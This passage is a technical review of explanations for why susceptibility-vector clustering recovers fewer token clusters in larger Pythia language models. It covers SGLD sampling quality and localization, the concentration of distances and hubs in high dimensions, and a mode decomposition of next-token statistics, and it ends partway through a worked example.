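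Having too few draws is therefore a fairly weak explanation for the drop. The sampling argument is stronger when it is based on where the draws lie. If the sampled weights are so far from the trained ones that the network no longer works properly, even a million independent draws would give measurements of the wrong network.

### A test with known answers

Judging a sampler requires a problem with a known answer. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built such a test from *deep linear networks*, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row, with no non-linear step such as ReLU in between. A single matrix could compute the same output, but the extra matrices make the set of best weights much more complicated. For example, suppose a network computes $abx$ from an input $x$ and the correct output is always zero. The loss is then zero wherever $a=0$ or $b=0$, so the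 best weights form a cross instead of a single point.

The quantity they test is the *local learning coefficient*, written $\lambda$. Take all the weights near $w^*$ whose loss exceeds the trained loss by at most $s$. As $s$ shrinks towards zero, the volume of this region shrinks as

$$V(s) \approx c\,s^{\lambda}\,(-\log s)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number, equal to 1 in simple cases. With two weights and a loss of $u^2+v^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi s$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is just $u^2$ and $v$ can take any value nearby, the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt{s}$, and $\lambda=\frac{1}{2}$. With a loss of $u^4$, the strip has width $2s^{1/4}$, and $\lambda=\frac{1}{4}$. The coefficient is therefore a count of the directions that the data constrain. An ordinary direction adds one half, a flatter one adds less, and a free one adds nothing.

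Researchers estimate it from the average loss of the draws:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\langle L_n(w)\rangle - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

If the draws have a loss 0.5 above that of the trained network and $n\beta=10$, the estimate is 5.

The same formula gives the sampling explanation some of its best support. The average rise in loss among the draws is $\hat\lambda/n\beta$. If the data constrain more directions in a larger model, its $\lambda$ is higher, and at a fixed inverse temperature the loss rises more. Gordon and colleagues raised the inverse temperature by a factor of 3.3 for their two largest models, while the number of parameters rose a hundredfold from the smallest to the largest. $\lambda$ need not grow in proportion to the parameters, but if it grows by more than a factor of 3.3, the draws for Pythia-1.4B have a higher excess loss than those for Pythia-14M. The losses of the draws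 would settle this, but Gordon and colleagues do not report them.

For certain deep linear networks, mathematicians have derived $\lambda$ exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared these values with estimates from five samplers, in networks of roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. The samplers were plain SGLD, SGLD with the RMSProp preconditioner, a version modelled on the Adam optimiser, and two methods that use momentum. The RMSProp and Adam versions did best, giving accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranking two networks correctly. Plain SGLD could also reach an average error near zero, but only at step sizes where a significant share of its runs broke down.

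Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, the estimates exceed the theoretical maximum, half the number of weights, by orders of magnitude. The Adam version gets worse gradually, with no clear sign of failure. In a small attention-only transformer trained on the Pile, where the true coefficients are unknown, the RMSProp version gave consistent estimates for individual heads over the course of training, but plain SGLD did not.

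Gordon and colleagues were therefore already using the best sampler in this comparison. The same two methods performed best in every size class, which suggests that a thousandfold increase in parameters need not make a well-tuned chain unreliable. But the test is easier than their analysis. The learning coefficient depends on a single average, while a susceptibility analysis of Pythia-1.4B needs 780,000 covariances for each of 410 components. Hitchcock and Hoogland also point out that deep linear networks lack some of the complicated minima that other networks can have. Even in the test, the RMSProp version tended to overestimate the coefficient at less complicated minima, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could study only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

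There is also no proof that any of these samplers converges to the right distribution. The usual proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance from some centre. In a deep linear network with $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so with three layers the gradient can grow as the fifth power of the distance. Earlier work shows that such growth makes the chain diverge when the algorithm uses exact gradients. Hitchcock and Hoogland treat the good local results as an unexplained empirical fact. Researchers who move to a larger transformer have no theorem for predicting when the method will stop working.

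### Chains that wreck the model: the Pythia-1B study

The best evidence that draws can end up in the wrong place comes from Pythia-1B, a model close in size to the largest one that Gordon and colleagues studied. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) gave the model strings of nested brackets and looked at how it predicts the next closing bracket, which it gets right about 60% of the time. They wanted to know whether the components that matter for this task are also those whose weights the loss constrains most, which required draws that leave the model's predictions intact.

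They therefore defined a region of acceptable weights. Inside it, the *KL divergence* between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the trained model must be at most 0.02 nats. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. The loss may change by at most 0.1 and the accuracy by at most two percentage points.

Then they ran SGLD with the default settings of a standard software library: a localization strength of 100, an inverse temperature of 636, and 160 steps. They tried four attention heads, one MLP block and the full model, each at four stages of training, with two chains per case. None of the 48 chains ended inside the region. The median displacement was 2.96 times the typical size of a weight in the same matrix at the smaller of two step sizes, and 6.88 times at the larger. The median KL divergence at the smaller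 step size was 1.56 nats, nearly 80 times the limit.

For the fully trained model, however, the loss on the closing brackets fell from 1.38 to 0.81 at the smaller step size, because the gradient steps had trained the model further on the brackets in the sample. As a result, the estimated learning coefficient was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, although a count of constrained directions cannot be negative.

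An earlier set of runs by Ji and colleagues used much weaker localization (0.1 for the full model) and an inverse temperature of 1.77. In those runs, the full model's average loss rose from 1.38 to 10.56. A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of $\ln 50{,}304$, or 10.83, so the sampled networks were hardly better than random guessing. At each step, the loss gradient typically contributed about a hundred-thousandth as much as the noise.

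Localization strong enough to keep the draws close to the trained model leaves almost no trace of the posterior's own shape in them. To keep each weight within about 5% of its typical size, Ji and colleagues would need a localization strength of about 700,000. At that strength the loss gradient becomes negligible, and the chain samples only the *prior*, the round cloud that the localization term defines on its own. By the variance formula, with $\gamma = 700{,}000$ and $n\beta = 636$, the loss matters at least as much as the localization only in directions with a curvature of at least 1,100.

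A localization strength of 700,000 gives each weight a spread of 0.0012, which is 5% of the typical weight, so a typical weight in Pythia-1B is about 0.024. Gordon and colleagues use a localization strength of 300, which gives a spread of 0.058, or roughly 2.4 times that typical weight. Wider networks also tend to have smaller individual weights, because each output adds up more of them. A fixed localization strength of 300 therefore probably allows a larger relative change in Pythia-1.4B than in Pythia-14M. If so, the sampler damages the large model more, and the cluster count would fall for a reason unrelated to what the model learned.

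But Ji and colleagues used a different sampler from Gordon and colleagues. It had weaker localization and no preconditioner in the main set of runs, and its chains were 100 times shorter than those for Pythia-1.4B. They also measured the loss on a single artificial task, which a model can lose the ability to do while still predicting ordinary text fairly well. Their result makes it likely that displacement is a problem at this scale, but doesn't show how large it was in the Pythia-1.4B analysis.

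The far-off draws still contained some signal. During training, estimates from the weakly localized chains rose with the model's ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket. The median partial correlation was 0.46, controlling for overall loss, weight size and training step. None of the measurements from inside the region tracked this ability. Ji and colleagues conclude that such chains respond to how the loss grows at larger distances, a trend that the components share, and reveal little about the role of any one component. That would be a serious problem for clustering, because the row correction leaves only the differences between components.

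### What happens without the loss term

Gordon and colleagues ran an experiment that imitates a very bad sampler. They set the inverse temperature to zero for Pythia-14M, which removes the loss from the distribution and leaves only Gaussian noise around the trained weights. They then computed the covariances between the losses as before, on the same tokens. They wanted to check that the shape of the posterior matters, but the experiment also shows what happens to the clusters if the loss has too little influence on the draws.

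| Pythia-14M | Normal sampling | Gaussian noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Variance explained by first principal component | 71% | 87% |
| Average token entropy within a cluster | 1.23 | 0.94 |

The count falls to 288, which is within the range of 241 to 358 for the five larger models. So changing only the sampler, with the same network and text, can produce a drop of the size seen in those models. The clusters are also smaller, so the count understates the loss. If none overlap, they contain about 163,000 tokens, or 21% of the sample, compared with 64% under normal sampling.

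The first principal component accounts for 87% of the variance, which means that the network's components respond almost in unison and little remains to tell tokens apart. The lower entropy means that each cluster contains a narrower mix of tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer form separate clusters. One cluster for the start of closing HTML tags remains, but none for the start of opening tags. The method still groups similar strings, but it tends to lose distinctions that depend on a token's function.

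The larger models could have a milder form of the same problem. At an inverse temperature of 3 and a localization strength of 300, the loss matters as much as the localization only in directions where the curvature reaches 100. Raising the inverse temperature to 10 lowers this threshold to 30. If fewer of the important directions in a larger model exceed the threshold, its posterior is closer to a round cloud, and its vectors should look more like those from the Gaussian experiment.

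But the similar counts may not have a common cause, since many changes could bring 510 down to about 288. Gordon and colleagues ran the Gaussian experiment only on the smallest model. They don't report the first principal component for the larger models, so we don't know whether the components there respond in unison to the same degree. The Gaussian experiment also shows that a method can find hundreds of clusters without using the posterior, so the readable clusters in Pythia-1.4B are not evidence that its sampler worked well.

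### Better sampling and its price

The sampling explanation could still hold even though researchers already use these methods on much larger models. According to Ji and colleagues, other groups have applied learning-coefficient estimates and related susceptibility methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores the outputs of other models. The computation is clearly possible at that scale, but Ji and colleagues note that those studies had no independently identified mechanism to check the results against and no standard for how far the draws may move. An estimate that runs without errors and changes smoothly during training may still come from badly damaged networks.

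The pattern of the counts is a more serious objection. If sampling gets steadily harder with the number of parameters, clusters should keep disappearing as models grow, but nearly all of the drop has happened by 70 million parameters. The higher inverse temperature may have offset the difficulty in the two largest models, but Pythia-160M produced more clusters than Pythia-70M with the same inverse temperature and shorter chains. Sampling could explain this pattern only if its quality depends heavily on how well the settings happen to suit each model. That is possible, given how sensitive the samplers were to step size in Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests.

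The remedy depends on the type of error. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Longer gaps between draws also help, and they take relatively little compute, because each recorded draw requires the loss on all 780,000 tokens while an ordinary step needs only a batch of 16. But if the chain is sampling networks that no longer work, running it longer will not solve the problem. In the runs by Ji and colleagues, the noise moved the weights further from their trained values with every step.

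Solving that problem requires changing the distribution itself. Ji and colleagues changed one component at a time, drawing its weights from a Gaussian with a chosen radius. They measured displacements relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix, so a given radius means the same relative change everywhere. They checked every draw against the region of acceptable weights and counted draws with lower loss more heavily. At a radius of 2.5% of the typical weight, all 256 draws stayed inside the region for 99.96% of the tested combinations of component and training stage. At 20%, this was true for only 52%.

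They also ran chains with a Metropolis step, which computes the loss on the full sample after every proposed move and rejects some of the moves that raise it. This corrects for errors that SGLD ignores. Four chains per component, with 512 or more recorded states each, passed standard convergence checks for all 144 components of the trained Pythia-1B. The results ranked the components almost exactly as the curvature of the loss alone did (correlation 0.997), so at these settings careful sampling added almost nothing to a direct calculation of curvature.

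Raising the inverse temperature should reveal more of the posterior's shape, but it makes sampling harder. When Ji and colleagues tried values of 100,000 and above, many chains failed the checks. The steepest directions required tiny steps, so the weights moved too slowly along all the others. Better preconditioners may help, though nobody has yet shown that they restore clusters in a larger Pythia model. Better sampling would also help other methods, such as Bayesian influence functions, which use covariances from SGLD to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

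Computing time limits how many of these remedies researchers can try. Gordon and colleagues used 40 H200 processors for each of the two largest models and 16 at a time for the 14-, 70- and 160-million-parameter models. They did not log the exact use, but at five days per run this comes to at most 1,920 processor-hours for a smaller model and 4,800 for a larger one. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of draws, halving the random error for Pythia-1.4B could take up to 19,200 processor-hours. Tuning could take even more, since every new combination of localization strength, inverse temperature and step size needs its own chains. A first step that needs less compute would be to record the loss of the sampled networks, which would show whether they still predict text.

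## The distance explanation: neighbours mean less among many noisy coordinates

The search could miss a group of similar tokens in Pythia-1.4B even if every entry of a susceptibility vector were as accurate as in Pythia-14M and the tokens still shared a pattern of responses. It uses only the Euclidean distances between tokens, and a squared distance adds up the squared differences over all components, 32 in the smallest model and 410 in the two largest. If two kinds of token differ clearly in 20 of 410 components, random differences in the other 390 can outweigh those differences. Gordon and colleagues suggested this as one cause of the drop. If they are right, a better way of comparing vectors would recover the groups without new sampling.

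### When all distances become alike

Database researchers met this problem when they searched for similar images by comparing long lists of numbers. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general result about it. Draw a fixed number of data points independently from one distribution in $m$ dimensions, and draw a query point independently of them. Let $d_m$ be the distance from the query to a data point, and let $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ be the distances to the nearest and the farthest point. If, for some power $p>0$,

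$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{d_m^{\,p}}{\mathbb{E}[d_m^{\,p}]}\right)=0,$$

then for every $\varepsilon>0$

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}P\big[D_{\max}\le(1+\varepsilon)\,D_{\min}\big]=1.$$

The condition means that the spread of the distances becomes negligible relative to their average, so the farthest point is hardly farther away than the nearest. For example, if points have $m$ independent standard normal coordinates, the squared distance between two points has mean $2m$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8m}$. The relative spread is therefore $\sqrt{2/m}$, which is 25% for 32 coordinates and 7% for 410.

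The condition can hold even when the coordinates are not independent. Beyer and colleagues built an example that meets it in which each coordinate contains half of the previous one and the variances keep growing. Points on a straight line do not meet it, however many coordinates describe them, because they vary along only one dimension.

The contrast between near and far points shrinks sharply within the first 20 dimensions. In simulations with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest in one dimension. This ratio had fallen by a factor of about a million by ten dimensions, and it was about 4 at 20 dimensions. Points on a flat plane inside a 100-dimensional space kept the high contrast of one- or two-dimensional data.

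The theorem concerns points from a single distribution and a query with no special relation to any of them. If it applied to the token graph, these numbers would rule out the analysis of Pythia-14M too, since its vectors have 32 coordinates. Beyer and colleagues point out that neighbours stay meaningful when the data form tight clusters and the query lies inside one. Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger also argue, in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases*, that the case against high-dimensional neighbours depends on overly restrictive assumptions. In the token graph, every query is itself a data point, and a closing bracket in a formula has hundreds of closely similar tokens in the sample.

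Similar distances leave the nearest token unchanged, but a small error can then reverse the order. They also make the link strengths in the neighbour graph nearly equal. If all 45 neighbours of a token are almost equally far away, every link has a strength of about 0.37, and the graph records only which tokens are neighbours.

### How noise hides a fixed difference

The damage from errors is easy to calculate in a simple model where all tokens in a group share one underlying response pattern. Each measured vector is this pattern plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance $s^2$ in each of $H$ coordinates. The error can represent noise from the sampler or real differences between tokens that are unrelated to the group.

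Subtracting two vectors from the same group cancels the pattern and leaves the difference of two errors, with variance $2s^2$ per coordinate. The square of that difference has mean $2s^2$ and variance $8s^4$, because the square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance $v$ has variance $2v^2$. Adding up $H$ independent squares gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2Hs^2,\qquad \mathrm{SD}\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = s^2\sqrt{8H}.$$

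If a second group's pattern lies at a squared distance of $64s^2$ from the first group's, the average squared distance between tokens of different groups is $2Hs^2+64s^2$. With 32 coordinates, the averages are $64s^2$ within a group and $128s^2$ between groups. The standard deviation within a group is $16s^2$, so the gap between the averages is 4 standard deviations. With the same two patterns and 410 coordinates, the averages are $820s^2$ and $884s^2$. The gap is still $64s^2$, but the standard deviation has grown to about $57s^2$, so the gap is only 1.1 standard deviations.

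About 2% of the time with 32 coordinates, and 19% of the time with 410, a random outsider is closer to a randomly chosen token than a random member of the token's own group. The share of outsiders among a token's neighbours in the graph can be much higher, because the graph keeps only the 45 nearest tokens and outsiders may far outnumber group members. Suppose the group has 976 members, the average cluster size in Pythia-14M, and 100,000 other tokens share the second pattern. With 32 coordinates, practically all 45 neighbours of a typical member belong to its own group, but with 410, roughly two thirds are outsiders, so the search has little chance of finding a set with few links to the rest.

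### If the new coordinates also carry signal

The calculation holds the separation fixed while $H$ grows, so it assumes that every extra component contributes only noise. Suppose instead that each component separates the two groups by $2s^2$, which gives the same $64s^2$ for 32 components. The separation is then $2Hs^2$, and in standard deviations it is

$$\frac{2Hs^2}{s^2\sqrt{8H}}=\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}},$$

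which grows with $H$. More coordinates now make the groups easier to tell apart:

| Components | Gap with a fixed separation (SDs) | Gap if every component separates (SDs) | Clusters found |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 32 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 510 |
| 56 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 358 and 254 |
| 158 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 311 |
| 410 | 1.1 | 14.3 | 241 and 249 |

If only a share $f$ of the components separates the groups, the gap is $f\sqrt{H/2}$ standard deviations. A model with 410 components has the same gap as the smallest model, 4 standard deviations, when $f$ is 28%, or about 115 components. So the distance explanation works only if most of the components in a large model don't help tell a typical pair of groups apart.

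Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010) complain in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?* that many publications confuse the loss of contrast between distances with the presence of irrelevant coordinates. To study the two separately, they generated data sets with 10 to 640 coordinates, mostly of 10,000 points in 100 clusters. In one series every coordinate helped to define the clusters, while in another only the first ten did and the rest were uniform noise. Contrast fell in both series, as the smallest distance grew much faster than the gap between the smallest and the largest. A researcher who checked only the contrast would therefore learn little about whether the clusters were still recoverable.

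In some of the other series, the relevant coordinates differ from cluster to cluster. These series are probably the closest to a language model. An attention head that continues repeated sequences may respond clearly to repeated names but only randomly to prepositions. If heads in larger models specialise more, a smaller share of the components is relevant to each group of tokens, even though every component is relevant to some group.

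The cluster counts fit the fixed-separation case only loosely. The gap shrinks by almost two thirds from 56 to 410 components, yet the two largest models have about as many clusters as Pythia-70M. But the number of clusters need not change linearly with the gap, since many groups in Pythia-14M may already have been barely separate.

### Hubs: tokens on everybody's list

In high dimensions, a neighbour graph can also become lopsided, with a few points appearing among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call these points *hubs*, and points that are neighbours of few or no others *antihubs*. They drew 10,000 points with independent normal coordinates and counted how often each appeared among the $k=5$ nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is 5 in any dimension, because every point has exactly five neighbours.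 But the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, was 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

Hubs arise because some points lie closer to the centre of the data than others, and in any number of dimensions, a point near the centre is closer on average to the other points. As the dimension rises, typical points move outwards to a thin shell around the centre, but the shell stays about as thick, so some points always lie a little further in than the rest. Radovanović and colleagues proved for normal data that, once the dimension is large enough, the difference in average distance between these points and typical ones keeps growing with dimension, so hubs are not an accident of a small sample.

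Real data usually have fewer hubs than their number of columns would suggest. Across 50 real data sets, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of columns but 0.80 with the *intrinsic dimension*, an estimate of how many coordinates the data need given the dependencies between columns. Radovanović and colleagues also shuffled the values within each column, which removes these dependencies but keeps each column's distribution. In a set of handwritten-digit measurements with 216 columns and an intrinsic dimension of about 8, shuffling raised the skewness from 0.8 to 5.5. Pythia-1.4B's 410 components may therefore behave like far fewer dimensions if many of them vary together, and the intrinsic dimension of its vectors would be a better guide to hubs than the number of components.

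Whether hubs harm the cluster search depends on where they are. In clustered data they tend to lie near the centres of individual clusters, where they help to hold the group together. But the main body of tokens will also have hubs, and these can take up places on the neighbour lists of small groups nearby. The graph's links run in both directions, so a random walk that reaches such a hub can continue to hundreds of unrelated tokens. The self-tuning link weights offer limited protection. Gordon and colleagues say that the weights keep the *average* total link strength roughly equal between data sets of different dimension, but the total can still differ greatly between tokens.

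One way to avoid hubs is to link every pair of tokens closer than a fixed distance, instead of giving each token 45 neighbours. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs do not occur in such graphs. But no single distance would suit both the dense main body and the sparse outer regions, where the clusters are.

Hubs also cause trouble when researchers build the graph. Comparing 780,000 tokens pairwise means computing about 300 billion distances, so researchers often use approximate methods for data sets this large. One popular method, NN-Descent, works well only on data of low intrinsic dimension, and *NN-Descent on High-Dimensional Data* (Bratić, Houle and colleagues, 2018) links its failures to hubs. A graph built this way could miss some of the true nearest neighbours, and could miss more in a model with more independent components.

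### What standardising and row-centring repair

Even accurate coordinates can give a misleading distance if several of them measure the same thing. If ten attention heads respond identically to whether a token is in code, a difference of 1 in that response adds 10 to the squared distance, while the same difference in a response that only one head has adds 1. Gordon and colleagues' Gaussian-noise experiment produced fewer clusters, and they give the stronger correlation between its components as a reason.

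Standardising the columns does not remove this redundancy. It gives each of the ten columns the same variance as every other column, so they still count ten times. Row-centring, which subtracts each token's mean, removes one kind of redundancy, a response that all components share equally. Suppose every pair of standardised columns has the same correlation $\rho$. The shared direction then has variance $1+(H-1)\rho$, and every other direction has variance $1-\rho$. In Pythia-14M, the main direction has 71% of the variance, which would correspond to a $\rho$ of about 0.7. Row-centring would delete this direction and leave 31 directions with equal variance.

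In a real model, the correlations are unlikely to be so uniform. If the heads in early layers vary together and those in late layers vary together, tokens will differ in the contrast between early and late layers. Row-centring does not remove this contrast because its positive and negative entries cancel in the average. A model with 24 layers may have more such contrasts than one with 6.

A large shared direction also affects how strongly distances concentrate. For normally distributed data with variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_H$ along the principal components, the relative spread of squared distances is

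$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{D}},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $D$ acts as an effective number of dimensions. If one component has 71% of the variance, $D$ is at most $1/0.71^2$, or about 2. Pythia-14M's vectors would then have high contrast between distances before the correction, but nearly all of it would reflect how strongly a token moves the whole network. Removing that component raises $D$ to as much as 31, which makes the distances more alike but more informative about the kind of token.

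Standardising can also amplify noise. Suppose that one component's responses have a standard deviation of 10, with an error of 1, and another's have a standard deviation of 0.5 and consist entirely of error. In the raw data, the second component contributes 1/400 as much as the first to the average squared distance. After standardising, both contribute the same. If a large model has many heads that respond weakly to almost everything, standardising gives the noise from each of them as much weight as any other component's responses. Leaving the columns unscaled would not be a good solution, though, because a component's scale also depends on things like how many weights it has.

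### Other ways to compare the same vectors

Alternatives to the standardised distance take little extra computation to try, since they reuse vectors that took up to five days to produce. Each works only under certain conditions.

*Whitening* extends standardisation from single columns to all directions. It uses the distance

$$d^2(x,y)=(x-y)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-y),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the columns. After row-centring, one direction has no variance and has to be left out of the inverse. Ten identical heads would now count once, which solves the problem of redundancy. But whitening gives every remaining direction the same weight, so it amplifies directions that contain only noise. It suits data in which the small directions are as trustworthy as the large ones.

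A common compromise keeps only the directions with the most variance. This would be risky here because the search is meant to find small clusters, which hardly affect the variance, so the directions that separate them could be discarded. For example, if 60 tokens out of 780,000 lie 5 standard deviations away from the rest in some direction, they add only about 0.002 to a variance of 1. Radovanović and colleagues also warn that reducing the dimension may not easily remove hubs.

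Another option is to *weight each coordinate by its reliability*. Gordon and colleagues ran four chains per model, so one could compute every susceptibility twice, from two chains each time. For component $i$, let $r_i$ be the correlation between the two sets of values across all tokens. If the errors of the two halves are independent, $r_i$ estimates the share of the column's variance that is not sampling error. For a standardised column the error variance is then $1-r_i$. To maximise the gap between groups relative to the spread within them, one should multiply the squared difference in coordinate $i$ by a weight proportional to

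$$\frac{r_i}{(1-r_i)^2},$$

provided that the groups differ more where the signal is stronger. A column with $r_i=0.8$ gets 64 times the weight of one with $r_i=0.2$.

The weighting can fail because a repeatable value is not always relevant. If all four chains drift into the same region of damaged networks, their shared error counts as signal. A head that matters for a few hundred tokens but is noise for the other 779,000 will have a low $r_i$, so the weighting suppresses it even for the tokens where it is useful.

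*Shared-neighbour similarity* leaves the coordinates alone and compares neighbour lists. If $NN_s(x)$ is the set of the $s$ nearest neighbours of $x$, the similarity of two tokens is

$$\frac{\lvert NN_s(x)\cap NN_s(y)\rvert}{s}.$$

Two tokens with 30 of their 45 neighbours in common score 0.67. Two random lists of 45 from 780,000 tokens would share 0.003 tokens on average. The overlap combines evidence from 45 distances, so an error in any one of them matters less. Tokens that enter the two lists by chance will mostly be different, so they add little to the overlap. Houle and colleagues report that, across widely varying test data, rankings based on shared neighbours held up better in high dimensions than the distances used to find those neighbours.

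This can work only while the lists still contain a fair number of related tokens. Ideally, each list would have about as many entries as the cluster has members, so no single length suits both small and large clusters. Hubs can inflate the overlap, since two unrelated tokens may share the same few popular neighbours. The gain over the existing search may be modest anyway, because the search's random walk already stays longer in regions where neighbour lists overlap and so uses some of the same information.

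### Removing word length from a model's vectors

The best example of hidden structure in a larger model comes from activations rather than susceptibilities. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They looked for parallelograms such as *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*, where the step from *man* to *woman* should equal the step from *king* to *queen*. They also accepted trapezoids, in which the two steps are parallel but differ in length. They computed the differences between all pairs of vectors and grouped these differences with k-means. Each group should correspond to one relation, such as the one between a country and its capital.

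The search found mostly noise when applied to the atoms of sparse autoencoders. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's own activations in an early layer, using pairs of words with known relations. Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern did not form a good trapezoid there. The differences varied most along a direction that mainly encoded the difference in word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. The model may well need to represent length, but for this question length is a nuisance that dominates the distances. Other nuisance directions had no clear interpretation.

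They removed these directions with *linear discriminant analysis*, which requires a set of labelled groups. Let $S_b$ be the covariance between the groups' averages and $S_w$ the covariance within groups. The method looks for directions $v$ with a high ratio

$$\frac{v^{\top}S_b\,v}{v^{\top}S_w\,v}$$

and discards the others. Two pairs of words with the same relation can differ greatly in length, so length has a high variance within groups and drops out. After the projection, the differences formed much tighter groups, and the parallelograms and trapezoids became clear.

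This is direct evidence that a plain distance can hide structure in a model of this size, but weaker evidence of how much structure an unsupervised search would find. The method selects directions because they separate the labelled groups, so some improvement on the same word pairs is guaranteed. It also requires someone to specify the relations in advance, while the cluster search is meant to find patterns that nobody has listed.

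The 510 clusters from Pythia-14M could supply the labels for susceptibility vectors, because all six models received the same tokens. One could fit the projection to half of these clusters in Pythia-1.4B and see whether the other half become easier to find. If they do, discarding those directions helps with many kinds of token, not just the ones used in the fit.

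## The richer-model explanation: more patterns act on each token

The third cause that Gordon and colleagues suggest is that larger models respond to more modes. In that case the loss of clusters would be real, and fewer tokens would fall into clean groups even if the susceptibilities were exact and the distance measure were perfect.

This argument depends on a formula that separates the text's contribution to a susceptibility vector from the model's. The formula starts from a precise definition of a pattern.

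### Modes in the text

Take contexts of one fixed length. Let $q(x)$ be the frequency of context $x$ and $q(y\mid x)$ the probability that token $y$ follows it. Chen and Murfet arrange these numbers in a large table, with a row for each token and a column for each context. In an equivalent form of their construction, the entries are $q(y\mid x)\sqrt{q(x)}$, so common contexts count for more. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the table as a sum of simpler tables:

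$$q(y\mid x)\sqrt{q(x)}=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,u_\alpha(y)\,w_\alpha(x)$$

Each term is a mode. It consists of a pattern over next tokens $u_\alpha$, a pattern over contexts $w_\alpha$, and a strength $s_\alpha$, called the singular value. The patterns over tokens have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and so are the patterns over contexts. With $c_\alpha(x)=w_\alpha(x)/\sqrt{q(x)}$, the decomposition becomes

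$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,c_\alpha(x)\,u_\alpha(y)$$

In the simplest case, one token always follows a certain context and never follows any other. Chen and Murfet prove that this pair is a mode by itself, with singular value $\sqrt{q(x)}$, where $q(x)$ is the probability of the context. The singular value is 0.01 if that probability is one in 10,000, and 0.001 if it is one in a million. The strongest modes in the Pile are less simple, and the examples Chen and Murfet computed involve punctuation, infinitives and line breaks.

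### Propensities and responses

The products $c_\alpha(x)\,u_\beta(y)$ can serve as building blocks for any table of numbers indexed by contexts and tokens, once one adds patterns of strength zero to complete the set. The losses $\ell_{xy}(w)$ of a network with weights $w$ form such a table, so

$$\ell_{xy}(w)=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}c_\alpha(x)\,u_\beta(y)\,\Phi_{\alpha\beta}(w)$$

$$\Phi_{\alpha\beta}(w)=\sum_{x',y'}q(x')\,c_\alpha(x')\,u_\beta(y')\,\ell_{x'y'}(w)$$

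$\Phi_{\alpha\beta}$ measures the part of the network's loss that varies along context pattern $\alpha$ and token pattern $\beta$. The average loss $L(w)$ weights each $\ell_{xy}$ by $q(x)\,q(y\mid x)$, and expanding $q(y\mid x)$ in its modes gives $L(w)=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\Phi_{\alpha\alpha}(w)$.

The susceptibility of a component $C$ is $-\mathrm{Cov}[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L]$, and the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances. Substituting both expansions and collecting the components into vectors gives

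$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}c_\alpha(x)\,u_\beta(y)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi$$

where $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ has one entry $-\mathrm{Cov}[\phi_C,\Phi_{\alpha\beta}]$ per component, and $\bar\chi=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\chi_{\alpha\alpha}$ is the same for every token. Gordon and colleagues call the product $c_\alpha(x)\,u_\beta(y)$ a *propensity*. It describes how strongly a pair of patterns is present in this token and its context, and it depends only on the text. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair of patterns, and it does not depend on the token.

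All six Pythia models received the same tokens, so the propensities were identical. Apart from measurement error, the vectors of Pythia-1.4B differ from those of Pythia-14M only because the models' responses differ. Subtracting one token's vector from another cancels the constant $\bar\chi$, so the distance between the two vectors depends only on the patterns in which the tokens differ and on the model's responses to those patterns. If two tokens differ only in patterns to which the model does not respond, they have the same vector.

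Baker and colleagues make the same point by writing the matrix of susceptibilities as a product of two matrices, one linking data to modes and the other linking modes to components. In Pythia-14M, the second matrix has only 32 columns, so the responses to hundreds of modes must share at most 32 dimensions.

The formula is an identity that holds for any complete set of patterns, so it cannot show that a network organises its responses along the modes of an SVD. The theory predicts clusters only if this hypothesis is roughly true and each token involves few modes.

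### A small example: what follows a full stop

Pythia-14M has several clusters of capitalised words after a full stop and a separate one for line breaks after a full stop. Gordon and colleagues reduce this to three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the context $x_C$, and a newline always follows $x_N$. After the ambiguous context $x_E$, a capitalised word comes with probability $a$ and a newline with probability $b=1-a$. With one column per context, the table is

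$$\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&a\\0&1&b\end{pmatrix}$$

For $a=b=1/2$, multiplying this table by its transpose gives

$$\frac13\begin{pmatrix}5/4&1/4\\1/4&5/4\end{pmatrix}$$

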